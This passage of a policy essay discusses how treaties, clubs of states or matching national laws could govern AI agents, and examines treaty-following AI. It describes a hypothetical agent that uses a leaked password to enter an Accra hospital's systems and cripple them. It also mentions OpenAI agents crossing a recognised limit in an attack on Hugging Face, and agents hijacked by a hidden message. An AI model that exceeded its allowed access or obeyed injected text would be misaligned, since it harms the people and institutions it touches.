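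**Trade measures.** The 1987 Montreal Protocol on chemicals that damage the ozone layer required its members to stop trading those chemicals with non-members, unless the non-member could show it was following the rules. Staying out therefore meant losing customers and suppliers, and every UN member has now joined.

Members of a treaty on agents could refuse to buy agent services from non-members, or to supply them with chips and hosting. The ozone treaty's exemption would be worth copying for individual companies, so that a careful developer did not lose its customers because of its government's policy. The large difference is that the United States was among the ozone treaty's main supporters. If it stayed out of a treaty on agents, members that applied a full ban would lose access to most of the leading agents. A ban would also be harder to enforce than one on physical goods, because customs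 officers can't stop an agent at a port.

The most practical approach is probably to borrow the audit from aviation and to set conditions on companies rather than boycott whole countries. Members would check one another's regulators, and any company that wanted to sell an agent or rent a server in a member country would have to accept the common duties.

### A hospital in Accra

Suppose the Netherlands and Ghana, but not the United States, have joined a treaty with duties to report incidents, keep logs and stop an agent on request. A start-up in Texas runs an agent on rented servers near Amsterdam to collect drug prices. One Saturday night the agent uses a leaked password to enter the pharmacy system of a hospital in Accra, then overloads it with queries. Staff work on paper for 30 hours and postpone 60 operations.

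The hospital sees an internet address belonging to a Dutch hosting company. Under the treaty, Ghana's regulator calls its Dutch counterpart, which orders the host to disconnect the machine and copy its disk. Neither the regulators nor the host need permission from Texas. The treaty helps most at this point, because it could cut a 30-hour outage to three or four hours.

Without the treaty, Ghana's police could still ask the Dutch police to preserve the data. Ghana, the Netherlands and the United States all belong to the Budapest Convention on Cybercrime, which provides for contacts available day and night. But the convention deals with crimes, and its offence of illegal access requires intent, so the request could stall once it became clear that nobody had meant to break in.

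The host's billing records lead to the start-up. The disk shows which commands the agent ran, but the user's instruction and the start-up's safety tests are in Texas, where neither regulator can demand them. American law lets the hospital's lawyers ask a federal court to order the start-up to hand over evidence for a foreign lawsuit, although the judge can refuse.

Compensation is harder to obtain. A Ghanaian court may rule for the hospital, but a Texas court could decline to enforce the judgment because the start-up had no dealings with Ghana. Suing in Texas would avoid that dispute but cost much more. Ghana's government has a weak claim against the United States, which has no treaty duty and knew nothing about the agent. It has no claim against the Netherlands, which acted within hours. If the Dutch regulator had ignored the call for a week, Ghana could have sought compensation from the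 Netherlands for the harm done that week.

Members could improve the hospital's position by regulating the companies that host servers. Dutch hosts might have to require foreign customers who run agents to appoint a representative in a member country and carry insurance. The hospital could then sue the representative and collect from the insurer, even though the United States had never joined. The start-up could respond by renting servers in Texas, and Ghana would again depend on American goodwill. The rule would therefore work better if member countries had more of the world's hosting capacity.

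Now suppose the start-up runs the same agent on an openly released model. The Dutch host can disconnect the machine just as quickly. But while the developer of a closed model could correct the fault for all its customers or cut off the start-up everywhere, the developer of an open model can't make anyone install a corrected version, and operators in 50 countries may keep running the faulty one.

If the start-up's founder then moves the agent to a computer at home in Texas, there is no Dutch host to call, no representative to sue and no developer with a copy of the logs, which leaves only the American police and the hospital's own security. A treaty could not remove existing copies of the model, but it could still prohibit companies in member countries from hosting a model with a known dangerous fault and advise hospitals and banks not to use it.

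The more useful duties therefore apply before release. Members could require a developer to test a model's hacking ability before publishing the weights, because nobody can reverse publication. But a developer in a non-member country could publish without testing, and people in member countries could download the model in an afternoon. Open models let a Ghanaian hospital run an agent on its own computers without depending on a foreign company. A treaty that heavily restricted open models would take that option away from the countries with the fewest alternatives.

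### Where governments stand

According to the Center on International Cooperation, 128 of 194 statements at the UN General Assembly in September 2026 mentioned AI, compared with five delegations that mentioned it four years earlier. Governments agree that AI is important, but they disagree about who should make the rules.

The United States opposes global regulation. In June, State Department official Jacob Helberg proposed partnerships among free-market economies instead and said that governments should approach AI "through the lens of opportunity" (IANS, *US rejects global AI governance*, 2026). White House science adviser Michael Kratsios told the Security Council on 23 September that worries about control were no reason to constrain AI with a "new global governance structure". At talks with Xi Jinping in Shenzhen in November, Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while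 Xi wanted the technology to remain under human control (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026).

China does not oppose international oversight within the UN, according to The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026). Its UN ambassador, Fu Cong, warned against forming a "petty us-vs.-them clique" and urged countries to promote open-source models. China might therefore accept a treaty among all states but would probably resent an agreement that excluded it, and strict limits on open models would conflict with its policy. It is also easy for China to support UN oversight while American opposition prevents it.

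Washington and Beijing have nonetheless agreed to a dialogue on AI and a channel for communicating about incidents, which they announced after Xi's visit to the United States in September. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) gave much the same account as the White House, except that the Americans call the technology "super intelligence". Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other.

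Even a loosely defined channel could be valuable. If an American developer's agent got into a Chinese power company's systems, a quick message that this was an accident might prevent retaliation. But under such a channel, no one would have to send the message, and the power company would have no right to read it.

In Shenzhen the two presidents also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. This has little direct bearing on commercial agents, but it suggests that the two governments can accept a narrow limit when both fear the same accident. They are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, where AsiaOne expects them to deal with tariffs.

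The EU already has its own binding rules, and some governments want common international ones. At a UN Security Council meeting, French foreign minister Jean-Noël Barrot urged countries to write rules within the UN, and British foreign secretary Ed Miliband said that the UK would seek a single set of global standards when it leads the G20 in 2027. Shang and Tan (2026) report in *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* that Russia's representative told the meeting that each country should decide on its own controls and that any dialogue should rest on consensus. Requiring consensus for every decision would let any one government block it.

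Smaller states are concerned about both controlling AI and having access to it. Liberia's ambassador, Lewis Brown, warned the Council against letting "today's hesitation" become "tomorrow's catastrophe". At the Barbados summit in November, participants wanted an international initiative to keep frontier models under human control, but they also proposed shared regional pools of the chips that run AI, according to Xinhua. Prime Minister Mia Mottley said that every country should be able to build and test AI on its own terms. The ozone treaty included a fund that helped poorer members pay for the switch to safer chemicals. Access to computing power could serve a similar purpose in a treaty on agents, giving countries with few developers a reason to accept duties that mostly protect others.

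The next formal step at the UN is the second Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. The first, in Geneva in July 2026, ended with a summary from its co-chairs. The ambassadors of South Korea and Saint Kitts and Nevis will chair the second. They must also lead consultations for governments to agree on "common understandings on priority areas", according to the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026). Those understandings will feed into a UN review of digital policy in September 2027.

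A common understanding is much less than a treaty, and the first co-chairs reported that governments still differed over the "scope, priorities and institutional forms" of AI governance. The UN's scientific panel will supply evidence for the Dialogue, but only on non-military uses, according to Global Issues' *UN panel calls for stronger safeguards as AI agents advance* (2026). Even if the May meeting agreed only on what counts as an incident, the US–China channel and national regulators could use the same definition.

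### A treaty, a club or matching laws

A treaty among all states would apply wherever an AI agent runs or causes harm, and would give Ghana the same formal standing as the United States. However, the Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) explains that including every state makes a process legitimate but also makes it hard to agree on more than the minimum they will all accept. Because the United States rejects global governance and Russia insists on consensus, a treaty negotiated now would probably contain few duties.

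Treaties can be slow, but some take effect quickly. The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea took nine years to negotiate and another twelve to come into force. The Montreal Protocol, which was in force within 16 months of its adoption, dealt with a small number of chemical producers whose home governments were mostly willing to be bound. AI also has a small number of leading developers, but the most important home government opposes binding rules.

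A club could start without it. The EU, Japan, the UK and Canada together have about 680 million people, a market few companies would abandon. To cover testing, the club could require any company that sells agents in a member country to follow the containment and reporting rules everywhere, including in its own laboratories. This rule would have applied to the test behind the Hugging Face attack, because OpenAI sells its products in all of those places.

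Washington would probably object that foreigners were regulating American laboratories. The Trump administration has threatened tariffs over other countries' digital rules, and some governments would decide that the standard was not worth a dispute. China might see the club as the kind of clique Fu described. Members could partly answer that complaint by admitting any country that met the standard and applying the same conditions to Chinese, American and European companies.

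Matching national laws would be quicker still. Legislatures could adopt the same list of forbidden acts, incident form and deadlines, and regulators could accept one another's audits. Of the three options, only this one is open to California, because American states can't make treaties but can copy a foreign statute. California, the most important home jurisdiction for developers, could therefore adopt much of the standard even if the federal government refused to negotiate.

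Matching laws can diverge over time. A legislature can amend its version after the next election, and Congress could override California's. Matching laws also don't oblige a Dutch regulator to respond to a request from Accra unless each law says so. A hospital abroad needs an express right to complain and to receive information, which a legislator focused on domestic voters may easily leave out.

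Governments would probably do best to start with matching laws, which they can pass now. The countries that have them could form a club with shared audits and conditions on hosting. A treaty among all states could then be short. It might require each government to name a contact, to preserve evidence on request and to stop an agent that is harming another country's hospital or power grid. Those duties require no judgement about how fast AI should develop. The United States and China could both be victims of such an accident, so they have some reason to agree, although neither has offered to.

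### Agents that obey a treaty's text

A more experimental idea is to build compliance into the agents. *Treaty-Following AI*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, proposes agents that follow their instructions except when that would breach a designated treaty. For example, if two governments agreed by treaty not to attack each other's hospitals, their agents would refuse orders to attack them.

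A government checking that a rival is keeping a promise about its agents would need to see what those agents do, which could expose military or commercial secrets. The article proposes agents that reliably refuse forbidden orders, so that inspectors might not have to read the orders. It also suggests that middle powers could make access to their markets conditional on agents meeting certain standards. It argues that states should be legally responsible for the acts of the treaty-following agents they deploy, so that a government can't blame its software for a breach.

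The article covers only agents that states deploy and leaves private ones for later work. This scope excludes every incident described so far, as well as the start-up in Texas. A government could require private developers to train agents in the same way, but it would need an ordinary statute and a regulator to enforce that requirement.

Reliability is a larger obstacle. Current models can read a legal text and often apply it sensibly, but an agent that recognises a limit may still cross it, as some of OpenAI's agents did in the attack on Hugging Face. An agent could break a treaty included in its instructions in the same way. An outsider might also hijack the agent with a hidden message claiming that the treaty had lapsed.

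Interpretation causes problems even when the agent works as intended. Diplomats often choose vague words because they can't agree on precise ones, and two governments' agents could read the same clause differently, each in its own government's favour. *Treaty-Following AI* considers using the standard international rules for interpreting treaties, or special rules with a tribunal to settle disputes. But a tribunal takes months, and an agent may have to decide in seconds whether a hospital's computer is off limits.

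With treaty-following agents, a government would no longer need to watch everything its rival's agents did. It would still need proof that the agents in use were the ones inspectors had tested, because the rival could show inspectors a treaty-following agent and then run a different one. If a model were openly released, anyone with the right skills could retrain the agent to ignore the treaty. The article presents its framework as dependent on solving such technical, legal and political problems. For now it is a research programme, and governments would still need inspectors, logs and a staffed contact point.
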